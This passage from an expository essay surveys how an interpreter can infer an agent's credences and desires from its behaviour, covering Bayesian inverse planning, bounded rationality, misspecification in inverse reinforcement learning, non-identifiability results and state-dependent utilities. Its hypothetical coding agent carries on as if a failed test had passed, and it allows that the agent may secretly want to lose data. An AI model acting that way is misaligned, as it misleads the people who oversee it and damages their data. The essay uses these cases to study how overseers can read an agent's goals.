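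In 2014 the team reported a Bayesian model fitted to the shapes' programmed states, without using people's answers. The model's conclusions still matched people's answers better than they matched the programmed states, probably because shapes in different states sometimes move in the same way, which leads both the model and people to wrong answers. A researcher who had compared the model only with human observers would have overestimated its accuracy.

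This result bears only indirectly on credences, because the Rutgers model inferred what a shape was trying to do but did not represent its beliefs. According to IGERT, the model combined the observed action with the probability of each state given the previous one, which is simpler than inverting a planner. People can also recover desires when behaviour is informative enough. In a predator–prey game reported in *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, participants worked out how much weight virtual predators gave to different features of the environment just by watching them.

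### Agents with known beliefs

A researcher can test whether an interpreter can recover an agent's beliefs by building an agent with known beliefs, letting it act, and comparing the interpreter's answer with those beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* for beliefs about how the world responds to actions. Their simulated users pursued their goals competently but misunderstood the controls. An interpreter who assumed that the users understood the controls would see only incompetence or infer the wrong goal.

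The method takes as input what the user wants in a set of training tasks and how the controls really work. It assumes that the user's choices follow a softmax, as in BToM, and searches for the mistaken understanding of the controls that would make the user's actions most probable.

In the simplest test, the user had to reach a target on a seven-by-seven grid but was wrong about which way it would move when it pressed each button. Seeing the user pursue a single target wasn't enough to identify these beliefs, because an interpreter could explain all the user's actions by supposing it thought every button led straight to the target. The estimates became more accurate as Reddy and colleagues added tasks with other targets. They were also more accurate when the user had the same misunderstanding everywhere on the grid than when it varied from square to square.

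Another simulated user steered an object that kept drifting after each push, but believed it would stop when the key was released. As a result, the object circled the target or flew out of bounds. From 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets, the method correctly inferred that the user believed there was no inertia.

These successes depended on knowing the user's desires. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle work without this information, but that learning the correct beliefs then usually becomes too difficult in practice. They showed that beliefs recovered from tasks with known goals could help infer what the user wanted in a new task. Estimating the user's rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than this two-stage procedure. Tasks with known goals are therefore valuable for interpreting AI agents, provided that the agent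 really has the goal it was given.

Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The method inferred that the players expected the game to run more slowly than it did. When a program used this inference to adjust the controls, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. The researchers take this as support for the inferred beliefs, but the players' true beliefs were unknown. The adjustments also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have made landing easier regardless of what the players believed.

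Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) tried to recover beliefs and desires together in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. Inverse rational control searches for an internal model of the world, possibly a mistaken one, under which an agent's behaviour is the best it could do. Their simulated agent had to reach a "firefly" that blinked once on the ground and disappeared. The agent could sense its own movement only imprecisely, so it had to keep estimating its position relative to the target.

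Kwon and colleagues inferred the agent's internal model from its actions and the positions of the agent and the firefly, without access to what the agent sensed or believed. They first trained a neural network to perform the task well under every internal model they were considering. They then searched for the model settings that made the observed actions most probable, sampling possible sequences of sensations because the real ones were hidden. With data from 500 fireflies, the estimates closely matched the agent's true settings for both its rewards and its understanding of the task. The paper shows this match in a graph but doesn't give a number for the error.

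Kwon's method may have succeeded at joint inference where Reddy's struggled because Kwon and colleagues specified the physics of the task in advance and allowed only a limited set of numbers to vary. Their simulated agent was also rational under the model they used to interpret it. They compared the agent's true settings with the estimated ones, which did not directly test whether the method correctly inferred how confident the agent was, at a given moment, that the firefly was close.

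More recent work has the same strengths and limits. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulates agents with biased beliefs, where a hidden number between 0 and 1 controls the bias. The interpreter estimates this number from the agent's observations and actions, and in the example shown, the estimate quickly approaches the true value as data accumulate. The researchers drew the true values from the same uniform distribution that the interpreter used as its prior.

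When both the prior and the forward model match the process that generated the data, Bayes' rule guarantees that the interpreter's probabilities are right on average. If a researcher simulated many students from the worked example, drawing equally from the four candidates, about 67% of those who went to look would have the high credence, matching the probability the interpreter assigns. If the simulated students walked out of habit instead, the figure would be 50%, but the interpreter would still assign 0.67. A test on matched agents can therefore find errors in an algorithm and show how much data it needs, but it cannot show that the assumptions are true of another agent.

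An interpreter can also recover how an agent works without attributing beliefs or desires to it. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* describes an artificial agent that adds up the digits it receives and chooses one action if the total is even and another if it is odd. From 50 sequences of 100 steps, the method recovered this decision process exactly, using a machine with three internal states. The result doesn't include a credence, and an engineer would still have to decide whether any of the machine's states counted as a belief.

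Inferring beliefs and rewards jointly remains difficult outside small tasks. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring what several interacting agents want, takes estimates of their beliefs as an input and leaves joint inference to future work. AI systems pose a further problem because nobody wrote their credences into them. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a simulator to train a model that interprets images and text. The simulator can calculate the exact probability of each answer given the evidence, which is the credence the model ought to have. The model's actual credence matches that probability only if the model has used its evidence correctly.

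## The rationality assumption

The largest assumption in the forward model is that the agent is rational. Davidson and Lewis made a similar assumption, which they called charity, and left the interpreter to judge how to apply it. An inverse-planning program applies charity through the likelihood, without a separate step. A combination of beliefs and desires that makes the observed action reasonable also makes it probable, so Bayes' rule favours that combination.

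### Charity as a likelihood

Baker and colleagues (2011) divide the assumption into two principles. Under the "principle of rational belief", the agent updates its credences by Bayes' rule when it sees something. Under the "principle of rational action", it chooses well given its credences and desires. In the BToM equation, the factor P(b₁ | o, b₀) represents the first principle and P(a | b₁, d) represents the second.

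The assumption of rational action corresponds to Lewis's Rationalization Principle. Lewis hoped to rule out any interpretation on which the person being interpreted had a better alternative, whereas the softmax only makes such interpretations less probable, unless β is very large. Suppose that Harold's walk to the library is 4 units better than staying in under one interpretation, and 4 units worse under another. With β at 0.5, the walk is about 7.4 times as probable under the first interpretation. The second can still be the more probable interpretation if other evidence favours it by more than that factor. Lewis expected interpreters to look for a reasonable compromise when his constraints conflicted, and the softmax gives them a way to calculate one part of it.

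BToM assumes rational belief more strictly than rational choice, because it has a parameter that allows for poor choices but none that allows for poor learning. A student in the model can fail to notice the Lebanese truck, but he cannot notice it and still doubt that it's there. BToM is equally strict about Davidson's demand for coherence, since every candidate mind has credences that add up to 1. His other demand, that an agent's simplest beliefs be about the things that cause them, corresponds roughly to the factor P(o | s), which links what the agent sees to what is in front of it.

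In another way, BToM assumes less than Lewis did. Lewis's version of charity covers everything Karl has ever learned, but BToM's rationality assumption covers only what the agent sees while the interpreter is watching. The student can start with any credences, however he came by them, so any assumption that they are reasonable has to come from the interpreter's prior.

BToM assumes that an agent always updates its beliefs correctly on what it observes, which could mislead an engineer. Suppose a coding agent opens a log that shows a failed test and then carries on as if the test had passed. BToM allows for the possibility that the agent overlooked the line or doesn't mind the failure, but not that it read the line and failed to update its belief.

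Davidson thought interpretation would be impossible without charity, and the softmax gives a precise version of this claim. If β is 0, every action is equally probable under every hypothesis, so no amount of observation changes the interpreter's probabilities from the prior.

### How much rationality to assume

The interpreter has to choose or infer a value for β between the extremes of no rationality and perfect rationality. In the worked example, the interpreter assumed β was 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for a much less reliable student and a much more reliable one.

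| β | Probability of the high credence | Probability of the strong desire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

A more reliable agent's actions are better evidence of its desires, but not always better evidence of its beliefs. With β at 0.05, the student often chooses badly. The probability that he goes to look is between 0.42 and 0.78 for all four candidates, so seeing him go changes the interpreter's opinion only slightly. With β at 5, he almost never goes unless looking is the better option, so seeing him go practically rules out the weak desire. But a student with the strong desire has reason to look whether his credence is 0.2 or 0.8, so his walk gives almost no evidence about his credence. The original figure of 0.67 is about the highest that any value of β produces in this example.

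In other cases a wrong β leads to a definite error, and more data doesn't correct it. Suppose the favourite truck is worth 20 units, the student's credence is 0.8 every day, and the interpreter knows all his utilities. Looking is then worth 3.2 units more than staying. If the student's β is 0.1, he goes to look on about 58% of days. An interpreter who assumes a β of 0.5 would expect him to go on 83% of days if the advantage were 3.2 units, and can explain the lower figure only by supposing that the advantage is smaller. After enough days, the interpreter will become nearly certain that the student's credence is about 0.62.

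Evans and colleagues put a uniform prior on the amount of noise in the agent's choices and infer it together with the agent's beliefs and utilities, rather than guessing it. This helps when an agent faces the same choice many times and its inconsistency is visible. The method still assumes that the agent makes random mistakes of the kind the softmax produces.

### Behaviour with no rational reading

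In the five food-truck scenarios that the 2017 analysis left out, the student starts on the right and walks around the left side of the building to check the far spot. Going around the right side would have been more efficient whatever he believed or wanted, so no hypothesis makes sense of his route. Baker and colleagues marked these scenarios on the graphs in their 2011 paper, where they account for most of the largest gaps between BToM's predictions and people's ratings.

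BToM still produces an inference when none of its candidate explanations fits the route well. The softmax gives every route some probability, so the program compares the bad explanations with each other. Suppose the student in the worked example could also reach the far spot by a longer route, which takes away 6 more units, and he chooses it. With β at 0.5, the program assigns probability 0.66 to the high credence and 0.88 to the strong desire. These figures are almost the same as before, although none of the four candidate combinations of credence and desire gives him a reason to take the longer route.

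The warning is in P(a), the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the average probability that the interpreter's hypotheses gave to the action. P(a) is 0.44 for the ordinary route and 0.02 for the long one. Any long series of actions has a low probability, so the interpreter should compare P(a) for the observed behaviour with P(a) for behaviour simulated from its own model. An engineer who receives an inferred credence should also ask for this comparison. However, it will not detect the student who takes the efficient route out of habit.

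### Agents that plan badly

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine* (2023) describes NIPE, a program that infers goals from verbal descriptions of behaviour. NIPE uses a softmax planner, which, according to the paper, covers only unsystematic departures from optimality. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An interpreter who treats mistakes as random will conclude that this person wants to smoke, since random mistakes would not all go in the same direction. The interpreter may still predict the person's smoking very well despite misjudging their wishes.

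Evans and colleagues therefore build a specific bias, hyperbolic discounting, into the planner. A reward after a delay of d is worth 1 / (1 + kd) times as much to the agent as an immediate one, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, it takes the $100. A "Naive" agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, whereas a "Sophisticated" agent does.

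In one scenario, a Naive agent called Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but passes a donut store and gives in to the temptation to eat there instead. Her path is inefficient for either destination, because another donut store was closer to where she started. The model infers that Alice is either acting almost at random or is Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the café to the donut store, or she would not have set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts when she passes them. Beth, who is Sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

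Including the bias in a model can reverse its conclusion about what an agent wants. When an agent ate donuts in two of three episodes, Evans and colleagues' model gave a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, only 54% thought the agent preferred the café.

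Allowing for more kinds of agent also makes beliefs harder to infer. Beth's detour leads towards the closed noodle shop, so a false belief about the shop could explain it just as well as a wish to avoid donuts. An interpreter who considers only rational agents can use the detour as evidence of the false belief, but one who also considers temptation has to divide the probability between the two explanations. In this case, both the model and the 40 people who wrote explanations of the route favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. The model did so because temptation explains the route only within a narrow range of utilities.

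An agent can also fail because it doesn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan, stops after examining a limited number of possible states, carries out the partial plan and then searches again. The limit varies randomly between searches. In one puzzle, the agent wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent doesn't realize that it needs to collect two other keys before using its first one to get closer to the blue gem. It uses the key too early and can no longer reach the gem. The model infers that the agent wanted the blue gem and planned badly.

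When an agent mistakenly makes a gem unreachable, a softmax planning model tends to infer that the agent didn't want that gem. The model computes the full solution for every goal, so it assigns the action a low probability for any agent that wants the gem. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues show this in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, using a puzzle in which an agent needs keys to reach gems. When the agent wasted a key on its way to the red gem, the softmax model lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem still within reach. At the same point, people recognized that the agent wanted the red gem.

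Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested whether their method could recover the true goals of simulated agents, some of which planned perfectly and some with the limits the method assumes. After a quarter of the agent's actions, the method ranked the true goal first in 74% of gem puzzles, compared with 44% for a softmax method that was given in advance the states the agent would visit. After three quarters, the softmax method was slightly ahead, with 80% against 74%. A softmax method that was not given those states could not finish its calculations and did no better than guessing. The main advantages of their method were therefore its speed and its earlier recognition of goals.

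The method also worked fairly well for agents that planned differently from its assumptions. Its late accuracy on five human players was 79% in the gem puzzles and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. With simulated agents that used a different rule of thumb to guide their search, accuracy ranged from 43% to 90% and was highest when the agents planned better than the method assumed. The later paper *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) combines the two ideas by limiting the agent's search and using a softmax with β to choose among actions.

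Alanqary and colleagues add two more kinds of mistake. Their agents sometimes perform an action they did not plan, and sometimes confuse the goal itself, as when someone who means to spell "cower" stacks the blocks as "cwoer". People immediately recognised the intended word, while the softmax model rated "power" as equally likely until the agent corrected itself. The full model matched people's judgements best overall, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.89 in two experiments. But the softmax model also did well in the block game when a planning mistake took only one or two moves to undo, so random noise is a reasonable substitute for bad planning when the consequences are small.

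Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both what an agent wants and how long it thought before acting. They describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one, but settles for the blue one when the orange one is harder to find, even though the best path to it is no longer than before. The softmax cannot explain this change because it depends only on how good each action is, not on how much thinking the agent would need to work that out.

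In a maze with simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, the method inferred how far each agent looked almost perfectly. It correctly predicted the agents' next moves 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a softmax model. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from the inferred rewards, so knowing how far an agent plans did not guarantee knowing what it wants. On real chess games, the method inferred longer thinking for stronger players and slower games, as it should, but its predictions were only slightly better than a rival method's, at 44.2% against 43.8%. Jacob and colleagues also assumed in the chess test that both players wanted to win.

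None of these three search models allows the agent to have false beliefs about its surroundings, which matters for inferring credences because a mistake can come from a false belief or from poor planning. The agent that wasted its key may have stopped thinking too early, or it may have believed that there was another key behind the door. A coding agent that deletes a file it later needs may have had a high credence that the file was useless, or it may never have considered the question. An interpreter that assumes perfect planning will attribute either mistake to a false belief, while one that assumes perfect knowledge will attribute it to poor planning. To distinguish these explanations, the interpreter needs a model that allows for both false beliefs and poor planning, and observations of situations where the two lead to different actions.

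An observer can sometimes learn what an agent wants even when it acts irrationally. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole whatever its preferences, while an overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for whichever reward it prefers. The overoptimistic agent's behavior therefore reveals more about its preferences, if the observer knows that it is overoptimistic. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related result for people making yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. An observer can learn exactly how they weigh one kind of error against the other, even if they decide suboptimally, and needs fewer observations when the decisions are more uncertain.

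### How wrong the model can be

No forward model will be exactly right, so an interpreter needs to know how much error is tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this mathematically for inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. They assume unlimited data, so that any remaining error comes from the model. They then ask whether the behaviour that is best under the inferred reward is also best under the true one. A stricter test is whether all possible ways of behaving rank in the same order under both rewards.

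An interpreter that assumes the agent is perfectly rational can go wrong if the agent departs from that assumption in any way. An interpreter that assumes a softmax agent will still infer a reward under which the right behaviour is optimal, as long as the real agent takes every action at least occasionally and, in each situation, takes the best actions most often. The pattern of the agent's mistakes doesn't otherwise matter. To rank all behaviours correctly, however, the interpreter can be wrong only about β, and the agent must actually follow a softmax.

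This result explains why the biased and short-sighted agents cause trouble. An agent that makes scattered mistakes still chooses the best action more often than any other. Alice doesn't, because whenever she walks past the donut store she does the same thing, which isn't what she would have chosen in advance. An agent that can't see far enough ahead likewise makes the same wrong move whenever it reaches the same difficult position.

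The interpreter can tolerate a wrong β because it can compensate by multiplying all the agent's rewards by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. It can't do this if it already knows some of the utilities. That is why the interpreter who knew what the truck and the walk were worth to the student, but was wrong about β, inferred a credence of 0.62 instead of 0.8. A theorem about the order of rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that inferred credences are right.

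Skalse and Abate also consider errors about the agent's discount rate, which sets how quickly rewards lose value with delay, and about how the world responds to its actions. Nearly every plausible model fails the test if either assumption is wrong. Suppose an agent can have 10 units one step away or 20 units five steps away, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8. The agent takes the nearer reward because that reward is worth 8 units to it now, while the farther one is worth about 6.6. An interpreter who assumes a factor of 0.9 will wrongly conclude that the farther reward is worth less than about 15 units before discounting.

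The result about how the world responds matters for beliefs because these theorems assume that the agent understands its environment. If it doesn't, it is planning for a different world from the one in the interpreter's model, and the inference is not robust to this kind of error. Reddy and colleagues' simulated users, who misunderstood the controls, are an example.

Under these theorems, any difference in the recommended behaviour is a failure. Skalse and Abate expect that a small error in the discount rate would usually lead to similar recommendations, but their 2023 analysis doesn't cover that case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. Skalse and Abate also doubt that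 anyone will completely remove misspecification from models of human behaviour, since a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

### One policy, many minds

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an interpreter cannot infer both an agent's planner and its desires from behaviour without further assumptions, however much behaviour they see. If they are right, an interpreter cannot avoid the wrong conclusions that a wrong planner leads to just by inferring the planner from behaviour as well.

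They assume the interpreter has the best possible evidence and knows the agent's complete policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. They define a planner as anything that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. An explanation of the agent is a pair of a planner and a reward, and it fits the evidence if the planner produces the observed policy when given that reward.

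Any reward whatever belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed policy regardless. So behaviour alone places no restriction on what the agent wants. For the coding agent that copies a database before changing it, the pairs that fit include these:

| Planner | Reward | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rational | High for intact data | To protect the data |
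| Mostly rational, but reversed | High for lost data | To lose the data, but it chooses badly |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what it does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | To do anything else |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |

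Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the last three pairs in the table consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a pair that fits can be. The reversed agent is also about as simple as the mostly rational one, because they differ only by two minus signs.

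The last step is the claim that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complicated than these. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. A reasonable account of a person has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. An account of a person's biases therefore contains information that is not in the person's behaviour.

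This step is weaker for simple artificial agents. The shortest description of a simulated student's behaviour may well be the planner and utilities that the researcher wrote, which would make the reasonable pair about as simple as the others. But simplicity still can't identify the right pair when the pairs are equally simple, and every agent is as simple as its reversed twin.

The same argument applies to physics, where physicists have not found it a problem. One could divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways without making the description much longer, but an absurd division makes the same predictions as a sensible one, and little else depends on the choice. The choice matters more for an AI agent, because an engineer deciding whether to trust the coding agent needs to know whether it wants to protect the data or lose it.

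Armstrong and Mindermann state their theorem for rewards, but it also applies to credences, since a false belief counts as part of the planner. Whether the interpreter can still infer credences depends on which planner-reward pairs it considers. Suppose the interpreter in the worked example also considers students with a β of −0.5 and all utilities reversed. The softmax depends only on β multiplied by an action's value, so each reversed student behaves exactly like his ordinary counterpart. The interpreter will never learn which kind of student it is watching, but it will still assign probability 0.67 to the high credence, because both counterparts have the same credences. If students ignore their utilities, however, their credences don't affect their actions, so watching them reveals nothing about what they believe.

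### What would narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that preferences are unknowable. People judge each other's desires all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They are claims about what an agent is likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational, that no amount of observed behaviour could establish.

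BToM makes several such assumptions. It assumes that β is positive, which excludes both reversed agents and indifferent ones. It also attaches utilities to meals and steps, which excludes an agent whose only wish is to do whatever it does. The theorem therefore shows that inverse planning gets its answers partly from assumptions that the agent's behaviour cannot confirm, but it doesn't refute inverse planning. Davidson might have expected this, since he treated charity as a condition of interpreting anyone, not as something interpreters discover by observation.

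Dennett justified assuming rationality on the grounds that it predicts behaviour, but this doesn't fully answer the theorem. When an interpreter has seen only a few actions, modelling the agent as mostly rational predicts new behaviour better than a list of its past actions does. But the reversed agent model makes the same predictions as the ordinary one in every new situation. The AI Alignment Forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes Dennett's predictor, who attributes desires in order to predict a system, from someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences and so needs the attribution itself to be right.

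Another way to narrow the choice is to learn how the agent plans from tasks with known goals, as Reddy and colleagues did for mistaken beliefs about controls, and then infer its goals in other tasks. If the agent is known to want intact data in the first set of tasks, the reversed explanation no longer fits. This method works only if the agent really has the known goals and plans the same way in the new tasks.

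Learning a whole planner is harder than learning a few mistaken beliefs. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn how a biased agent plans without specifying its biases in advance. They replaced the exact planner with a differentiable one, which a computer can adjust gradually to fit data. Learning the planner sometimes led to better inferences about rewards than assuming the wrong bias did, but the accuracy lost by giving up the exact planner was much larger than this gain. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the interpreter learns from data but also builds in what psychologists know about human biases. No comparable body of knowledge exists for AI agents, though researchers have begun to test how rationally language models choose.

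With an AI agent, the interpreter may also be able to examine its internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show why this is valuable. Alice has a strong hand, but her opponent, Bob, is playing so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats hers. She calls, which means she stays in and they compare cards. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this situation, the two rewards are exact opposites.

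They then give two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, so the same action follows from opposite beliefs combined with opposite desires. Only the code shows whether Alice wants money and thinks she will probably win, or wants Bob and thinks she will probably lose.

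This solution depends on knowing what the parts of the program stand for. The code has a variable named for the probability of winning, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the name doesn't guarantee that the variable represents that probability. The researcher Steven Byrnes raised the same difficulty on the AI Alignment Forum when he asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of a human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't without a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

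How much an engineer learns from looking inside an AI system depends on how the system was made. In a conventional chess program, the engineer wrote the search procedure and the rule that scores positions, so the planner is largely known and the interpreter can use it as the forward model. An agent built on a neural network has no labelled variable for its chance of success. The engineer may know the network's structure, its training data and the reward used in training, which make some planners more plausible than others. But training selects for behaviour that earned the reward, and an agent could have behaved that way for several reasons. To identify the right reason, the engineer would need to find something inside the network that works as a credence or a goal, and show that changing it changes the agent's actions as the forward model predicts.

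## What behaviour leaves open about credences

An engineer who read the planner in an agent's code could know exactly how the agent turns credences and utilities into actions, but still couldn't learn everything about its credences by watching it. Two agents with the same planner and different credences may behave identically in every situation, so no amount of observation would show which was which. Economists have worked on this problem for decades, because they also try to infer what people believe from what they choose.

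### Utilities that depend on the state

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is completely paralysed by an illness and may or may not recover within the year. An insurance policy costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. The interpreter wants to know her credence that he will recover.

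Buying the policy leaves her 10,000 dollars worse off if her husband recovers and 90,000 dollars better off if he doesn't. Tsakas assumes that, within each of these two states, twice as much money is worth twice as much to her. If a dollar is also worth the same to her in both states, she can be indifferent only if

credence in recovery × 10,000 = credence in paralysis × 90,000

which makes her credence in recovery 0.90.

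But money may be worth more to her if her husband recovers and they can spend it together. Suppose a dollar is then worth 81 times as much. Losing 10,000 dollars if he recovers is as bad as losing 810,000 if he doesn't, so she is indifferent if her credence in recovery is 0.10. The same choice therefore fits both a wife who is confident that her husband will recover and one who has almost given up hope. The figure of 0.90 depends on assuming that her utility for money is state-independent, meaning that it is the same whether or not he recovers.

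An interpreter can construct such a double, with different credences and utilities but the same preferences between options, for any agent that chooses between options with uncertain results. The interpreter multiplies the agent's credence in each state by any positive number, which can differ between states, and divides the utility of every outcome in that state by the same number. The interpreter then rescales the credences so that they add up to 1. This divides every option's expected utility by the same factor, so the options keep their order. If the interpreter also multiplies all the utilities by that factor, the expected utilities stay the same, and then even the agent's softmax mistakes can't be used to tell it from its double.

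In the worked example, a student with credence 0.2 and a utility of 48 for his favourite truck went to look for it with probability 0.55. The table compares him with a student whose credence is 0.8 and whose utilities depend on whether the favourite truck has come. The utilities take into account the effort of walking.

| Credence | Looks, truck there | Looks, truck absent | Stays, truck there | Stays, truck absent | Expected utility of looking | Expected utility of staying |
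|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 8 | 2.5 | 40 | 10.4 | 10 |

The second student is odd, because food from the near truck is worth 16 times as much to him on days when his favourite truck is absent. BToM excludes him by assigning each meal a single utility. This assumption is reasonable for lunch but not for every reward. Ramsey's procedure, for instance, infers Harold's credence that the library is open from his bets on it. If the prize is a book, it is worth less to Harold when the library is open, because he could borrow one there. The bets will then make him seem less confident that the library is open than he is.

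The interpreter can't test the assumption against the agent's choices, because a model in which money is worth the same in both states fits the wife's insurance decisions perfectly, whatever she believes. According to Tsakas, Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

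Some theorists have replied that the problem is harmless, because every version of the wife makes the same choices among bets. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, answers that people often want to know a belief for reasons other than predicting choices. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices doesn't care whether the expert plans to buy a house. Similarly, the engineer wants to know how likely the database change is to fail, not only whether the agent will copy the database first.

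Even rough knowledge of the wife's utilities would make her credence partially identifiable. If a dollar in either state is worth at most three times as much to her as a dollar in the other, her credence in recovery must be between 0.75 and 0.96.

Her choices can also show how much news changes her mind. Suppose that after an encouraging report from the doctors she becomes indifferent at a premium of 5,000 dollars instead of 10,000. An interpreter who assumes state-independent utility would calculate that her odds on recovery have risen from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2.1. If the report hasn't affected how much she values money in each state, her actual odds have risen by the same factor, wherever they started. A wife who began with a credence of 0.10 in recovery would now have a credence of 0.19.

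### Sequences of actions

When an agent acts over many steps, the interpreter has more behaviour to observe and more to explain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys inverse reinforcement learning and its older counterpart in economics. In the models it covers, an agent's beliefs are its credences about where each action will lead, such as a coding agent's credence that a database change will fail.

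Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the amount of information in the agent's policy. If an agent has ten possible states and four actions in each, its policy consists of 30 independent numbers, three for each state, since the four actions' probabilities add up to 1. To explain the policy, the interpreter needs 40 rewards, 360 numbers for the agent's credences about where its actions lead, and a discount factor. Watching the agent for longer improves the estimates of the 30 numbers, but there are still 371 more unknowns than numbers in the policy.

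Even if the interpreter knew the agent's credences and discount factor, there would still be 40 unknown rewards and only 30 numbers to infer them from. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that the ten missing numbers are the values of the ten states, where a state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. For any choice of these values, exactly one set of rewards produces the observed policy.

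The alternative rewards differ from the true ones by what computer scientists call reward shaping. Attach any number h to each state, and change the reward for each action as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × (expected h of the next state) − (h of the present state)

Here γ is the discount factor. The agent gains extra reward when it moves to a state and loses that reward when it leaves, so the ranking of routes doesn't change.

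Suppose a student's office has a left door to a courtyard and a right door to the street. He values lunch in the courtyard at 6 and lunch in the street at 4, doesn't care which door he uses, and doesn't discount the future. He usually goes left. Setting h to 6 for the courtyard and 0 everywhere else gives a second student, who values walking through the left door at 6 and lunch in the courtyard at 0, but still values lunch in the street at 4. For both students, going left is worth 6 in total and going right is worth 4, so they behave identically.

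If builders rearrange the corridors so that the left door leads to the street and the right door to the courtyard, the students prefer different doors. The first prefers the right door, by 6 to 4. The second prefers the left door, which gives him 6 units for the door and 4 for the lunch, while the right door gives him nothing. Rawat and Rust make the same point about a self-driving car that learns rewards from city traffic. If those rewards combine what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city and badly in the country.

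The engineer has a similar reason to care about the difference. A coding agent that always runs the backup command may want a copy of the data, or it may want to run the command for its own sake. The difference has no effect until an update changes what the command does.

Some predictions hold even when the rewards are uncertain. If someone offers the student 3 units to use the right door before the builders arrive, both versions of him will prefer that door, by 7 units to 6. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues that identifies classes of such predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict what an agent will do may therefore not need a full account of its beliefs and desires.

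One explanation that fits every policy is that the agent's reward for each action equals the logarithm of its probability of taking that action. This agent wants only to act as it does, like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, but Rawat and Rust give it an ordinary softmax planner that takes the future into account. So knowing the planner doesn't rule out this explanation.

If the interpreter doesn't know the student's beliefs about the doors either, a third explanation is that the student prefers lunch in the street and wrongly thinks the left door leads there. If he learns from experience, this explanation will fail after a few days. It will remain possible if the interpreter sees him only once, or if the student never finds out where he has been.

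### Why perfect choices hide confidence

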